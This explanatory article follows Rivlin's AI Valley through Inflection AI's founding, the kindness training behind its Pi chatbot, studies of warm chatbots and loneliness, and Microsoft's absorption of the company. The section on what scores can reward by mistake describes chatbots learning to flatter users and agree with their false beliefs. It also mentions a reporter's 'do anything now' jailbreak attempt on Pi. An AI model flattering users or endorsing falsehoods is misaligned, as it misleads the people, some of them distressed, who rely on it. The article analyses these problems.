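# Gary Rivlin's account of Inflection AI, Reid Hoffman and Mustafa Suleyman

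## How Rivlin reported the story, and how Inflection was founded

*AI Valley* is a 2025 book by the American journalist Gary Rivlin about the race among technology companies to make money from artificial intelligence. Much of it follows Inflection AI, a startup in Palo Alto, California. Reid Hoffman, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in early 2022. In May 2023 the company released a chatbot called Pi, short for "personal intelligence". In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of its staff.

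Pi, ChatGPT and the other chatbots in the book all run on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next words. In training, the program learns how strongly each word in a passage bears on the others. Suleyman's example, in Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, is a sentence that names Barack Obama as the 44th president of the United States, where the program has to connect the name with both the number and the country. The training text runs to hundreds of billions of words, and processing it can take a large bank of chips months. "Compute" is the industry's word for the computer time and chips needed to train and run a model. Rivlin (2026), in *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups*, an adapted extract from the book, writes that the compute for training one large model costs millions of dollars, with billions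 more needed if the product finds a wide audience.

### Rivlin's access, and its price

Rivlin covered the rise of the internet in the 1990s, has written for *Wired* and *The New York Times*, and has won a Pulitzer Prize. His book *AI Valley* began with an email in which Hoffman announced his first new company since co-founding LinkedIn. Rivlin told the story to a San Francisco audience in April 2025, according to Sandbox Labs AI's write-up of the event, also titled *AI Valley*. The notes to an episode of the podcast Everyday AI list a segment on the same "unexpected email".

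Rivlin first planned to follow three startups: Inflection, the video-generation company Runway and a smaller underdog. He expected to find the next Google in a dorm room, but the cost of building AI persuaded him that companies that were already large had the advantage. Inflection, with famous founders and more than $1.5 billion, became the centre of the book.

Hoffman became the main character of Rivlin's account. Rivlin told the San Francisco audience that he always tries to tell a story through characters, because following someone's journey is more entertaining. Hoffman also connected many of the events Rivlin wanted to cover. He was one of OpenAI's original investors in 2015, was investing in self-driving vehicles by 2017, sat on Microsoft's board and then co-founded Inflection. New Books Network's *Gary Rivlin, "AI Valley"* says that Hoffman got Rivlin into several companies, including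 Inflection and OpenAI, and that Rivlin followed founders and investors for "more than a year". The introduction to a short digest by Rivlin, in *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, puts the reporting at "two-plus years". Both figures could be right if the longer one covers the whole project.

In *Is AI a saviour or a demon?*, a review for the British magazine *Spear's*, Poole (2025) thought the arrangement had drawbacks. The book "sometimes reads like a hagiography of Hoffman", whom it describes as Silicon Valley's philosopher-king. It also takes Suleyman very seriously, although according to Poole few people think he contributed much technically at DeepMind, the London laboratory he co-founded. Rivlin even calls Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, "snide" for questioning Suleyman's skills. And the company at the centre of the story failed in the market and had its people absorbed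 by Microsoft, so it was not a turning point for the industry.

Rivlin's case for writing through characters explains why Hoffman appears in so many scenes, but it doesn't address the complaint that the portrait is too kind. Rivlin shows sympathy elsewhere too. "I loved Pi," he writes of Inflection's chatbot in *AI Valley*, a page on his own website. At the San Francisco event he placed himself among the "bloomers", Hoffman's name for people who are hopeful about AI but want sensible safeguards. Hoffman was an investor in Inflection. He had also been a Microsoft director since 2017, as Weinberg pointed out in *Microsoft's Inflection Deal Spotlights Reid Hoffman's Role* when Microsoft took on the startup's staff. None of this makes Rivlin's facts wrong, but his guide to the industry was a friend of one founder and had interests in both companies.

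Poole's complaint about the choice of company is weaker. If the question is whether a rich, well-connected startup could compete with Google and Microsoft, a failure is as informative as a success, though it is still only one case.

Another limit is that the email announced a company that already existed, so Rivlin cannot have watched the founding. The founders are the main witnesses to why Suleyman left Google, how he recruited Hoffman, what the two wanted from the company's legal form and why they later gave up. The sums raised and the release of Pi, however, were documented at the time in filings, company statements and the press.

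### Three founders

Hoffman studied symbolic systems at Stanford, a degree that covers artificial intelligence, language and the nature of thought. He told Elad Gil in *Fireside chat with Reid Hoffman on AI, Big Tech, & Society* that he had concluded thinking machines were a long way off and gone into business instead. He started a company called SocialNet, was on PayPal's founding team and co-founded LinkedIn, then joined the venture capital firm Greylock in 2009. Rivlin writes in the book that Hoffman put more money into OpenAI when Elon Musk's departure in 2018 left it short of cash.

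Suleyman came to AI from outside computer science. He dropped out of a philosophy degree at Oxford to start a telephone counselling charity, worked in local government and then became a mediator. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, he helped convene researchers and nonprofits working on deforestation, but the talks ended without an agreement. Facebook, meanwhile, had gained about a hundred million monthly users within a few years. Suleyman decided that change would come from technology, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, two researchers at University College London. Google bought it in 2014 for $650 million.

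Suleyman led the applied work at DeepMind. His teams built systems to find breast cancer in mammograms and diagnose eye diseases from scans, and he says they cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by 30 percent. He has not claimed to be a scientist. In Masters of Scale's *Empathy in AI*, an interview with Hoffman, he described slipping into lunchtime lectures on neuroscience and machine learning, not understanding all of them, and teaching himself how the systems worked "at a high level". That supports Poole on the technical point, but leaves open whether Suleyman was good at choosing products and running a company, which was his job at Inflection. Hassabis's investment in Inflection's first funding round is relevant to that question.

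Suleyman took leave from DeepMind in 2019 after several employees accused him of bullying, according to *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn* (Shin and Kahn, 2023). He discussed the complaints on Greylock's podcast with Hoffman, a close friend who was welcoming him to the firm. Suleyman said that "a couple of colleagues" had complained and that he had been demanding and relentless. "I really screwed up," he said, adding that he had worked with a coach since.

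Simonyan brought the scientific reputation. According to Suleyman's launch announcement for Greylock, he earned a doctorate at Oxford, where he designed the image-recognition network VGGNet, and sold his first company to DeepMind. At DeepMind he created and led the team that worked on scaling up deep learning systems. He also played a key part in AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

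### From Google to Greylock to a new company

Hoffman and Suleyman trace the idea for Inflection to Google. Suleyman moved from DeepMind to its parent company in 2020 and joined a group of five or six people working on a conversational model, later named LaMDA. He has described it as "ChatGPT way before ChatGPT". He tried to get it released and failed. He and Hoffman say this was because Google would not risk its search business. Rivlin told his San Francisco audience that Google was also cautious because public relations staff at every large company remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users taught it to post offensive messages. Both explanations may be true, though the founders' version is more flattering to a startup.

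Suleyman left Google and joined Greylock in January 2022 as a venture partner, with the stated job of advising and investing in young companies, and he soon had a company of his own. The book apparently describes a memo he drafted soon after arriving for a product called "myAI", a companion that would learn a user's preferences, remember earlier conversations, speak with empathy and in time book restaurants and buy gifts. This account is second-hand, from Lessonist's *AI Valley*, a blog digest whose text matches the opening of Blinkist's *AI Valley Book Summary*. Suleyman's launch announcement does not mention a memo, but it does include what the digest presents as the memo's central idea, that machines should learn human language so that people need not learn theirs.

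Hoffman told Gil that he had offered to chair the board and invest, and that Suleyman then asked him to be a co-founder. When Hoffman objected that he had a day job, Suleyman said a day a week would be enough, and Hoffman agreed. He remained a full-time partner at Greylock, which first housed the new company.

The founders announced Inflection in early March 2022, describing it only as a consumer products company built around AI. The Decoder (2022) reported that by mid-May the company had attracted Heinrich Küttler from Meta and Maarten Bosma and Rewon Child, both formerly of Google's AI research group. It was still small a year later, with about 30 employees, according to Konrad in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*.

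The founders set up Inflection as a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside profit. On a Greylock podcast in May 2023, Hoffman said that directors ordinarily decide based on shareholders' interests, with some latitude to favour the short or the long term. Suleyman said Inflection's directors had to balance stockholders' financial needs against the interests of users and of people who would be affected by the technology but never use it.

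He tied the company's legal form to how it would make money. Social media companies had profited by holding people's attention, and he wanted a source of income that gave Inflection no reason to keep anyone talking to Pi longer than was useful. He didn't say what that source would be. When Konrad asked how and when Inflection would charge for Pi, the company declined to comment.

Suleyman had tried to bind a company to good conduct once before. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, but he later told Hoffman that they had made a lot of mistakes in setting it up and that he was not sure it had been a success. He was similarly guarded about the public benefit corporation, which he called experimental and said would not solve every problem. His caution was sensible, because such a charter requires directors to consider the public purpose but does not specify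 how much weight to give it, and shareholders still elect the directors.

### $1.5 billion and 22,000 chips

Inflection's first funding became public in May 2022 through a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing showed $225 million, and NBC Connecticut reported that the valuation was undisclosed and the investors unknown. Inflection called this its seed round, a startup's first and usually modest investment, and Konrad remarked that the sum stretched the word "past recognition". A year later the company named its backers, who included Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Hassabis and the musician Will.i.am. Lessonist's digest adds figures missing from the company's list: $100 million from Greylock, the largest cheque in Greylock's history, $40 million from Hoffman, and a valuation of $1 billion for a company with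 no product.

On June 29, 2023, eight weeks after Pi's release, Inflection AI announced that it had raised another $1.3 billion, bringing its total funding to $1.525 billion. Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates and Schmidt led the round together with a new investor, the chipmaker Nvidia. The valuation usually given, $4 billion, comes from one unnamed source who spoke to the Reuters reporters Nishant and Hu. They also reported that the investment was a mix of cash and cloud credit, or prepaid computing time. Inflection did not disclose the proportions, according to BNN Bloomberg, so the cash portion of the $1.3 billion is unknown. Inflection already rented its computing from Microsoft and was filling its new machine with Nvidia's chips, so some of what the two companies invested was likely to come back to them as sales.

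The money was mainly for a cluster of 22,000 H100s, at the time Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, which Inflection was assembling with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. Inflection claimed that this was the largest AI cluster in the world and estimated that it would rank second on the standard list of supercomputers. Its stated capacity was 22 exaFLOPS, or 22 billion billion arithmetic operations a second, at the reduced numerical precision common in AI work. Each chip would therefore perform about a million billion operations a second. Suleyman told Hoffman that DeepMind's program for learning to play Atari games, a landmark of 2013, had used two million billion operations in all. A single H100 running at full speed could perform that many in two seconds.

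The chips were still being installed when the company made its announcement. Those already running were fast enough to complete a standard training test in 11 minutes, but that result doesn't show that all 22,000 were in place.

Before Pi's release, Hoffman had been relaxed about the cost. "A billion dollars is really not that much money," he told Gil, arguing that a shortage of compute would hold companies back more than a shortage of capital. He also expected only a handful of firms to provide the largest models, much as a few dominate cloud computing, but he still thought startups had plenty of room.

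In 2023 Pi did less than its rivals by design. It listened sympathetically but didn't write software or research reports, and a chatbot like that would not obviously have needed one of the most powerful computers in the world. But Inflection's investors were betting on something larger. Gates had said in May that whoever won the market for a personal agent would take people away from search engines and Amazon. Suleyman said the cluster would let Inflection train models at least ten times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Shin and Kahn reported that in Inflection's own tests, the model behind Pi beat the one behind the free version of ChatGPT but still trailed GPT-4, and the new chips were meant to close that gap.

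## How Pi was trained to be kind

Pi got its kind manner from a further stage of training, in which people judged its replies. More chips could make Inflection's model more capable but not kinder, because a large language model learns to predict the next word from text of every sort, patient and rude alike, and that task doesn't favour patient text.

### The personality team and the teachers

The company gave this work to what it called its "personality team". Rivlin (2025) writes that the team included several engineers, two linguists and Rachel Taylor, a former creative director of a London advertising agency. His article, *The Rise and Fall of Inflection's Emotionally Intelligent Chatbot*, is an extract from his book, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

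The team started by writing down that Pi should be kind and supportive, and not irritable, arrogant or combative. They then showed the model many comparisons between good and bad examples of a behaviour, and people scored the model's own replies numerically. An algorithm used the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely each next word is, and the team repeated the process. Anusha Balakrishnan, an engineer who worked on this stage, said the model learns to do more of what scored well and less of what scored badly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

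An invented example shows how one round might go. A user types that work was awful today, and the model produces two replies. One is "I'm sorry, that sounds draining. What happened?" The other is "Everyone has bad days. Try to plan better tomorrow." A person rates the first reply 6 and the second 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the model was equally likely to produce either, the average score is 4, so the first reply scored 2 points above average and the second 2 points below. In a simple version of the method, the algorithm changes the weights in proportion to those differences, and the chance of the sympathetic reply rises from 50 percent to, say, 55. Further rounds push it higher. Because the same weights produce all the model's replies, it may also become gentler in conversations that nobody scored, such as one with a user who has failed an exam.

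Rivlin contrasts this with a simpler practice, in which people only label the behaviour a model should avoid, such as sexual, violent or homophobic replies. Such labels would not help in the example, because neither reply contains anything forbidden. Scores can distinguish a good reply from a merely acceptable one, and much of kindness lies in that difference. But scores also depend more on taste, so it matters who gives them. Two people will usually agree that a reply is violent, but they may well disagree about whether it is warm or cloying.

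In the year before Pi's launch, Inflection hired around 600 part-time "teachers", including therapists, according to Erin Griffith's launch-week article for *The New York Times*, which the NZ Herald reprinted. They outnumbered the company's staff by about twenty to one. They worked to make Pi more sensitive, more accurate and, where it suited the conversation, more light-hearted. Rivlin's website also lists playwrights and comedians among the helpers. Suleyman would not name the underlying model or describe its training data in detail when Gizmodo interviewed him for *This ‘Companion’ AI Chatbot Convinced Me to Find a Therapist*, so what outsiders know about Pi's training comes largely from the people who did it.

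### What the scores can reward by mistake

RLHF makes a model better at earning high scores, which isn't quite the same as being good for the person it talks to. If the user with the awful day blames a colleague, a reply that agrees will often feel kinder than one that asks about the colleague's side, even though nobody could tell from the message who was at fault. If raters prefer agreement, the model learns to flatter. Questions can go wrong in a similar way. A question in a single reply shows interest, but a model that learns to end every reply with one can make a long conversation feel like an interview.

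Warmth can also make a model less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, and trained five language models on the result. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm versions were more likely to agree.

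Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to imitate warm examples, so they did not test RLHF itself. They also trained two of the models to be cold. Those did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors, not the extra training. Just telling models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. A company that wants a kind chatbot probably has to guard against this problem whichever method it uses.

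Another difficulty is that people tend to score a reply on first impressions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity at different strengths. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed feelings and took a personal interest in the user. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Overall, participants found the warmer versions no more helpful. Training on first impressions would therefore overstate how much people like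 this kind of warmth once they are used to it.

Early reviewers of Pi complained more about blandness than flattery. Griffith tried to pick fights with it and grew tired of its "relentless balance", though its questions about abortion laws and other heavy topics prompted some rethinking. When Konrad asked how to tell a boss about quitting, Pi asked whether the user was sure and then gave vague advice about honesty and respect. These short tests can't show how Pi treated someone who came back for months wanting agreement. Suleyman told Konrad that asking questions let Pi find out, over 10 or 20 exchanges, what a user really wanted to know or talk through. The questions also kept the user talking, which was awkward for a company that said it didn't want to maximise engagement.

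### A chatbot with deliberate limits

Suleyman promoted Pi partly by listing what it wouldn't do, telling Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, that it didn't write code, school essays, long lists or marketing strategies. Inflection trained Pi to keep its replies short, which made them less likely to become creepy or inappropriate. Suleyman also said that Pi shouldn't pretend to be human. The Express Tribune reported that the company had done "boundary training" to keep Pi out of romantic conversations, among other things. If a user seemed to want a therapist, Pi would explain that it wasn't one, and if someone talked about harming themselves or others, it would advise getting professional help.

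Some of these limits held in a brief test. Gizmodo's reporter tried a well-known trick, asking Pi to play a character that can "do anything now". Pi played along but still refused to write original content, invent nicknames for bullying people or help pick a lock. When the reporter later described some old troubles, Pi asked about therapy and suggested two websites for finding a therapist.

Suleyman gave two reasons for keeping Pi narrow. He told Kahn that Pi was more constrained because Inflection hadn't designed it "for generality", and he hoped this made it "a little bit more safe". He told Gizmodo that leaving out code, poems and legal letters freed much of the model for general knowledge and conversation, and that this was how the company had made Pi so empathetic.

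The safety argument is sound for some harms, since a chatbot that won't write code won't write malicious code. But Inflection kept intimate conversation with people who might be in distress, the use in which a bad reply could do the user the most damage. Adam Miner, a Stanford researcher and licensed psychologist, pointed out to Griffith that no licensing board oversees chatbots, as one does him. Inflection's safeguard was to refer people in crisis to professionals, which works only if the system detects the crisis. When Konrad asked how Inflection could tell that a user was upset, the company did not elaborate.

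Kahn doubted at launch that a validating but slightly boring listener could attract users when rivals also answered questions, summarised documents and made plans. Suleyman replied that conversation was only the first stage, and that Pi would later manage schedules and carry out tasks. He expected to charge a subscription eventually. That would fit his aim of not profiting from users' attention, but it doesn't explain why people would pay for Pi if a more capable chatbot would listen to them too.

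Later evidence favours Kahn's doubt. A third of the British adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues said beforehand that they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent had used one made for companionship.

### Rivlin's trial and Turkle's objection

Rivlin talked to Pi about a family worry, as an ordinary user might, instead of trying to make it misbehave, as reporters usually do with a new chatbot. He told the American radio programme Fresh Air in March 2025 that Pi had "just the right tone", if a little too perfect, and that it picked up on nuance and got his jokes. He said it asked the right sort of questions, though probably too many, and gave him things to think about. Although he says on his website that he loves Pi, he told Fresh Air that its sympathy "didn't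 mean anything to me".

He explained his reaction by quoting what Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with machines, had told Griffith when Pi came out: "The performance of empathy is not empathy." Rivlin took this to mean that a bot has no concern for the user behind its kind words, only algorithms that generate the right question. Turkle also worried that such conversations encourage us "to forget what makes people special". In her view, companion, therapist and best friend are among the few roles in which people need other people.

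Rivlin agrees that Pi felt nothing, but he replies that some people have nobody to talk to, and others can't spend a few hundred dollars a week on a therapist. Without a chatbot, these people may have no conversation at all. Who is right depends on whether sympathetic chatbots make lonely people less lonely, and whether they draw people away from one another. Turkle's distinction can't settle that, because a conversation might help someone even if only one side has feelings.

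### Do sympathetic chatbots help lonely people?

So far, studies of other chatbots support a weaker claim than Rivlin's: a sympathetic chatbot can improve someone's mood, but there is little sign that it relieves loneliness over time. Researchers led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a fellow student they didn't know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in, much as Inflection wanted Pi to do. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

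Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Talking to Sam did no more for loneliness than writing in the journal, though students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing. Sam's messages also expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Li suspects that the students who talked to Sam missed the chance to give support as well as receive it, since students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. This fits Turkle's view that people need other people for some things.

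The trial had limits that matter for Rivlin's argument. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the student pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, which may have helped them trust each other, and that most participants weren't severely lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thought chatbots might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly, who are the people Rivlin had in mind.

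*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Users with fewer close contacts were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and people who did so reported lower well-being. If the chatbots made up for missing friends, having few friends should have mattered less to those users, but the researchers found no evidence that it did. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether the chatbots made people unhappy or unhappy people sought them out.

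Most of the same researchers later followed 439 Character.AI users for about a year. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reported another correlation, between sustained social use and slightly lower well-being, and found that less in-person time with other people accounted for most of it.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives firmer evidence on reliance because participants were randomly assigned to versions of the model. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points. They raised reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, by nearly 3 points. Topic affected reliance more than warmth did. People who talked about emotional and personal matters scored almost 9 points higher than those who discussed politics. That difference is probably more relevant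 to Pi, since people mainly used it for emotional conversation. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

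Chatbots may help people who can't afford a therapist. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots such as ChatGPT for their mental health. The users described better relationships and healing from trauma and loss, but also asked for better safeguards. The interviews show that some users feel helped, but with so few people and no comparison group, they can't show how many do or whether another kind of support would have helped as much. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots designed for psychological support had good results, but Inflection said clearly that Pi was not a therapist.

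## Why the founders gave up, and how the Microsoft deal worked

Pi was free to use, so Inflection relied on its investors' money. In the autumn of 2023, Hoffman and Suleyman met to discuss the company's uncertain future. Inflection was about 18 months old and had announced its $1.3 billion funding round less than six months earlier. Rivlin opens his extract in *Bloomberg Businessweek* with their conversation, and the passage also appears as Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025).

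### Millions of users and a $2 billion bill

Rivlin writes that Pi quickly attracted millions of monthly users. In March 2024 Inflection claimed millions of weekly users, as Kylie Robison reported in Fortune. Most startups would be pleased with that many in their product's first year, but it was very few for a company whose stated aim was a personal AI "for everyone".

The best comparison of Pi with its rivals comes from *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on the Microsoft deal. The CMA compared visits from the UK to the websites of 14 chatbots in February 2024. ChatGPT had 60 to 70 percent of them, Google's Gemini 10 to 20 percent and Character.ai 5 to 10 percent. Pi had less than 5 percent and came tenth, well behind ninth place. Its visits barely grew between January and April,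 while many rivals gained a lot. The exact ranking is unreliable because the figures leave out mobile apps and Microsoft picked the 14 chatbots ad hoc, but these flaws can't explain the wide gap between Pi and ChatGPT.

The CMA found Pi's model broadly comparable to many competitors' models in general intelligence and accuracy. Pi's manner was supposed to set it apart, and the CMA asked other developers how much emotional intelligence mattered. One thought it very important for chatbots. Several others weren't focusing on it, or ranked it alongside accuracy, price and speed. Another expected it to matter more in uses such as online therapy but to remain "a marginal differentiator, at best" in ordinary chatbots. The CMA concluded that competitors could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if consumers came to value them. Since nobody had an objective measure of emotional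 intelligence, Inflection would have struggled to prove it was ahead.

Meanwhile, costs were rising. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion in two years. By early 2024, Rivlin writes, the founders realised they needed another $2 billion to fund their plans for the next 12 months, and perhaps $4 billion or $6 billion after that. This would have brought the total to between $7.5 billion and $9.5 billion.

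Subscriptions could hardly have covered that. At an assumed $20 a month, Inflection would have needed more than eight million people paying all year to raise $2 billion. Pi had millions of users, but none was paying, and usually only a fraction of a free product's users will. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to fund Inflection's model development because Pi's user base was too small.

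Microsoft could find $2 billion far more easily than Inflection could. Its 2023 revenue was about $212 billion, so it took in $2 billion every three and a half days. Inflection had to persuade investors to pay again each year, while its product was losing ground to rivals.

The founders estimated that their ambitions would cost $2 billion, but a less ambitious company could have spent less. Inflection had taken first steps towards selling to businesses, including a waiting list on its website. But its leaders had picked the team for its interest in consumer products, and the potential business customers who spoke to the CMA saw nothing in Inflection's offer that they couldn't get elsewhere. When the founders gave up on the company they had wanted to build, they could probably have kept a smaller one going.

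### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft and Inflection signed a letter of intent on March 1, 2024, and announced the deal on March 19. People in the industry now call this kind of deal a reverse acquihire, in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The arrangement was unfamiliar at the time, and according to an extract on Rivlin's website, people on social media said they had never seen a founder leave a startup this way.

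Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them. The CMA identified several connected agreements:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees individually, and no offer depended on how many others accepted.
- Inflection licensed its technology to Microsoft. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
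- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft for recruiting the staff. Microsoft made no job offers until it had this waiver.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- For a transition period, some of the people Microsoft had hired would give Inflection technical support.

Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. According to a Bloomberg report in the Daily Maverick, Inflection no longer planned to build a consumer product and was seeking a partial refund from CoreWeave, its partner on the 22,000-chip machine.

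The CMA removed the prices from its published decision as confidential. The usual figure, about $650 million, comes from reporters' unnamed sources. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes published it first, in The Information, and Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) gave the same figure from its own source. Bloomberg reported that $620 million was for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver. The total equals more than $9 million per employee.

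Most of the money was formally for software, but Microsoft's own explanation suggests it mainly wanted the people. Microsoft told the CMA it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no interest in Pi, Pi's users or another trademark. The licence also had some commercial use, because Microsoft could offer Inflection's models to customers of its cloud service, Azure.

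### How the investors came out whole

Microsoft's fee was about 43 percent of what Inflection had raised, but Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all the investors would have "a good outcome today". Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*, citing The Information, reported that investors in the $225 million round would receive 1.5 times their money and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times. The early investors would therefore receive $337.5 million and the later ones $1.43 billion. The total, nearly $1.77 billion, is about $1.1 billion more than Microsoft's fee.

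*Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Inflection would combine Microsoft's fee with its cash on hand to pay investors $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in. But cash could have covered all of this only if Inflection had spent just $400 million or so in two years and then emptied its accounts. Part of the $1.3 billion investment had also come as cloud credit, which a company can't simply pass on to its shareholders.

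Silicon UK offers the more plausible explanation that the reported returns included the value of the shares investors still held in Inflection. This fits the account of Reuters's source, who mentioned payments only to Greylock, the investment firm Dragoneer and "some other investors". If this is right, part of some investors' reported return was stock in a company that had just lost nearly all its staff. Hoffman expected "good future upside" from it. Robison doubted this because Inflection's technology seemed likely to be worth less without the people who had built it.

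Either way, the investors' return was good only compared with losing their money. A return of 1.1 times is a gain of 10 percent, on an investment that had valued Inflection at a reported $4 billion nine months earlier. They got even that partly because the founders chose to stop while there was still cash to return.

### Microsoft's insurance against OpenAI

Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI and built Copilot on its models. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only minutes before announcing it. Nadella offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Faced with mass departures, the board took Altman back after five days. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, writes that, according to people familiar with Nadella's thinking, the crisis left him shaken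 and convinced him to hedge his bets. Suleyman's team was the "Plan B" that would build Microsoft's own models as insurance against OpenAI and try to win more users for Copilot.

The timing supports this account, because Hoffman and Suleyman were worrying about Inflection's future in the same season that Nadella learned how exposed he was. Robison noticed that Nadella's offer to OpenAI's staff had worked the same way as the later Inflection deal, in that Microsoft would have gained the people without buying the company.

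It is less clear why Microsoft didn't simply buy Inflection. Microsoft told the CMA that a purchase would have brought no material synergies, meaning no significant benefit from combining the businesses. Robison pointed to competition law, since US regulators were already examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and she couldn't imagine them letting an acquisition of Inflection go unchallenged. The two reasons are compatible, as Microsoft had little use for Pi and buying Inflection would have risked trouble with regulators.

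The deal was of little use as insurance in its first two years. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from training models above a certain size, and the first general-purpose language model that Suleyman's division tested in public, in August 2025, ranked far down the performance rankings. Copilot still had about 20 million weekly users a year into Suleyman's tenure, according to press reports that Kahn cites, while ChatGPT was growing toward 900 million. Suleyman couldn't produce a consumer hit even with Microsoft's money and customers, so it is doubtful that another $2 billion would have saved Pi.

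### Hoffman on both sides

Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection, was still on Microsoft's board when it made the deal, and Reuters's source named his firm, Greylock, among the investors getting money back. He had a duty as a director to see that Microsoft didn't overpay, even though he would gain as an Inflection investor if it did.

Robison wrote that if Microsoft had bought Inflection, Hoffman would no doubt have had to recuse himself from the decision. Because the deal wasn't an acquisition, she thought it raised questions about how it had come about and on what terms. Hoffman had also faced possible conflicts of interest earlier, at OpenAI. He cited them when he resigned from its board, because he wanted to invest in companies that used its software, although the news site Semafor reported that he was privately unhappy about being asked to leave.

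Hoffman's public response to the Inflection deal was the LinkedIn post. He called it a "good day for everyone involved in Inflection", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and thanked Greylock and other early backers in the passage that Siegler quoted on the website Spyglass. These remarks might reassure Inflection's investors, but Microsoft's shareholders can't learn from them whether he took part in their company's decision.

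The price is probably the smaller concern, since $650 million was little more than a day's revenue for Microsoft. Inflection's access to Microsoft may have mattered more. Few struggling startups have a founder on the board of the company best placed to rescue them, and the known facts don't show whether Inflection would have got the same offer without Hoffman on Microsoft's board.

### A merger, but a harmless one

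The CMA opened its formal inquiry in July 2024 and reached its decision on September 4. It first had to decide whether a deal in which nobody bought a company could count as a merger. Under British law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. Merely hiring people or buying equipment on the open market doesn't qualify. Microsoft argued that it had done no more than that, noting that some Inflection employees had stayed or gone elsewhere, that those who left had resigned one by one, and that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology.

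The CMA disagreed, reasoning that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so it is worth little without people who can keep developing it. Nearly all of Inflection's people had moved to Microsoft together. They brought established projects and ways of working, and continued Inflection's consumer work there. Microsoft could not have gained such a team by hiring the same number of people who had never worked together. The CMA added that a team with the relevant know-how might count as an enterprise even if the buyer acquired nothing else.

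For the CMA to review the deal, the two businesses also had to account for at least a quarter of the UK supply of some product. The CMA chose chatbots as the product. Copilot and Pi each had less than 5 percent of web visits, so together they fell well short. The CMA reached 60 to 70 percent by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI's policy through its 2019 investment. On these figures, the CMA could review the deal only because of Microsoft's tie to OpenAI, a dependence Nadella was trying to reduce.

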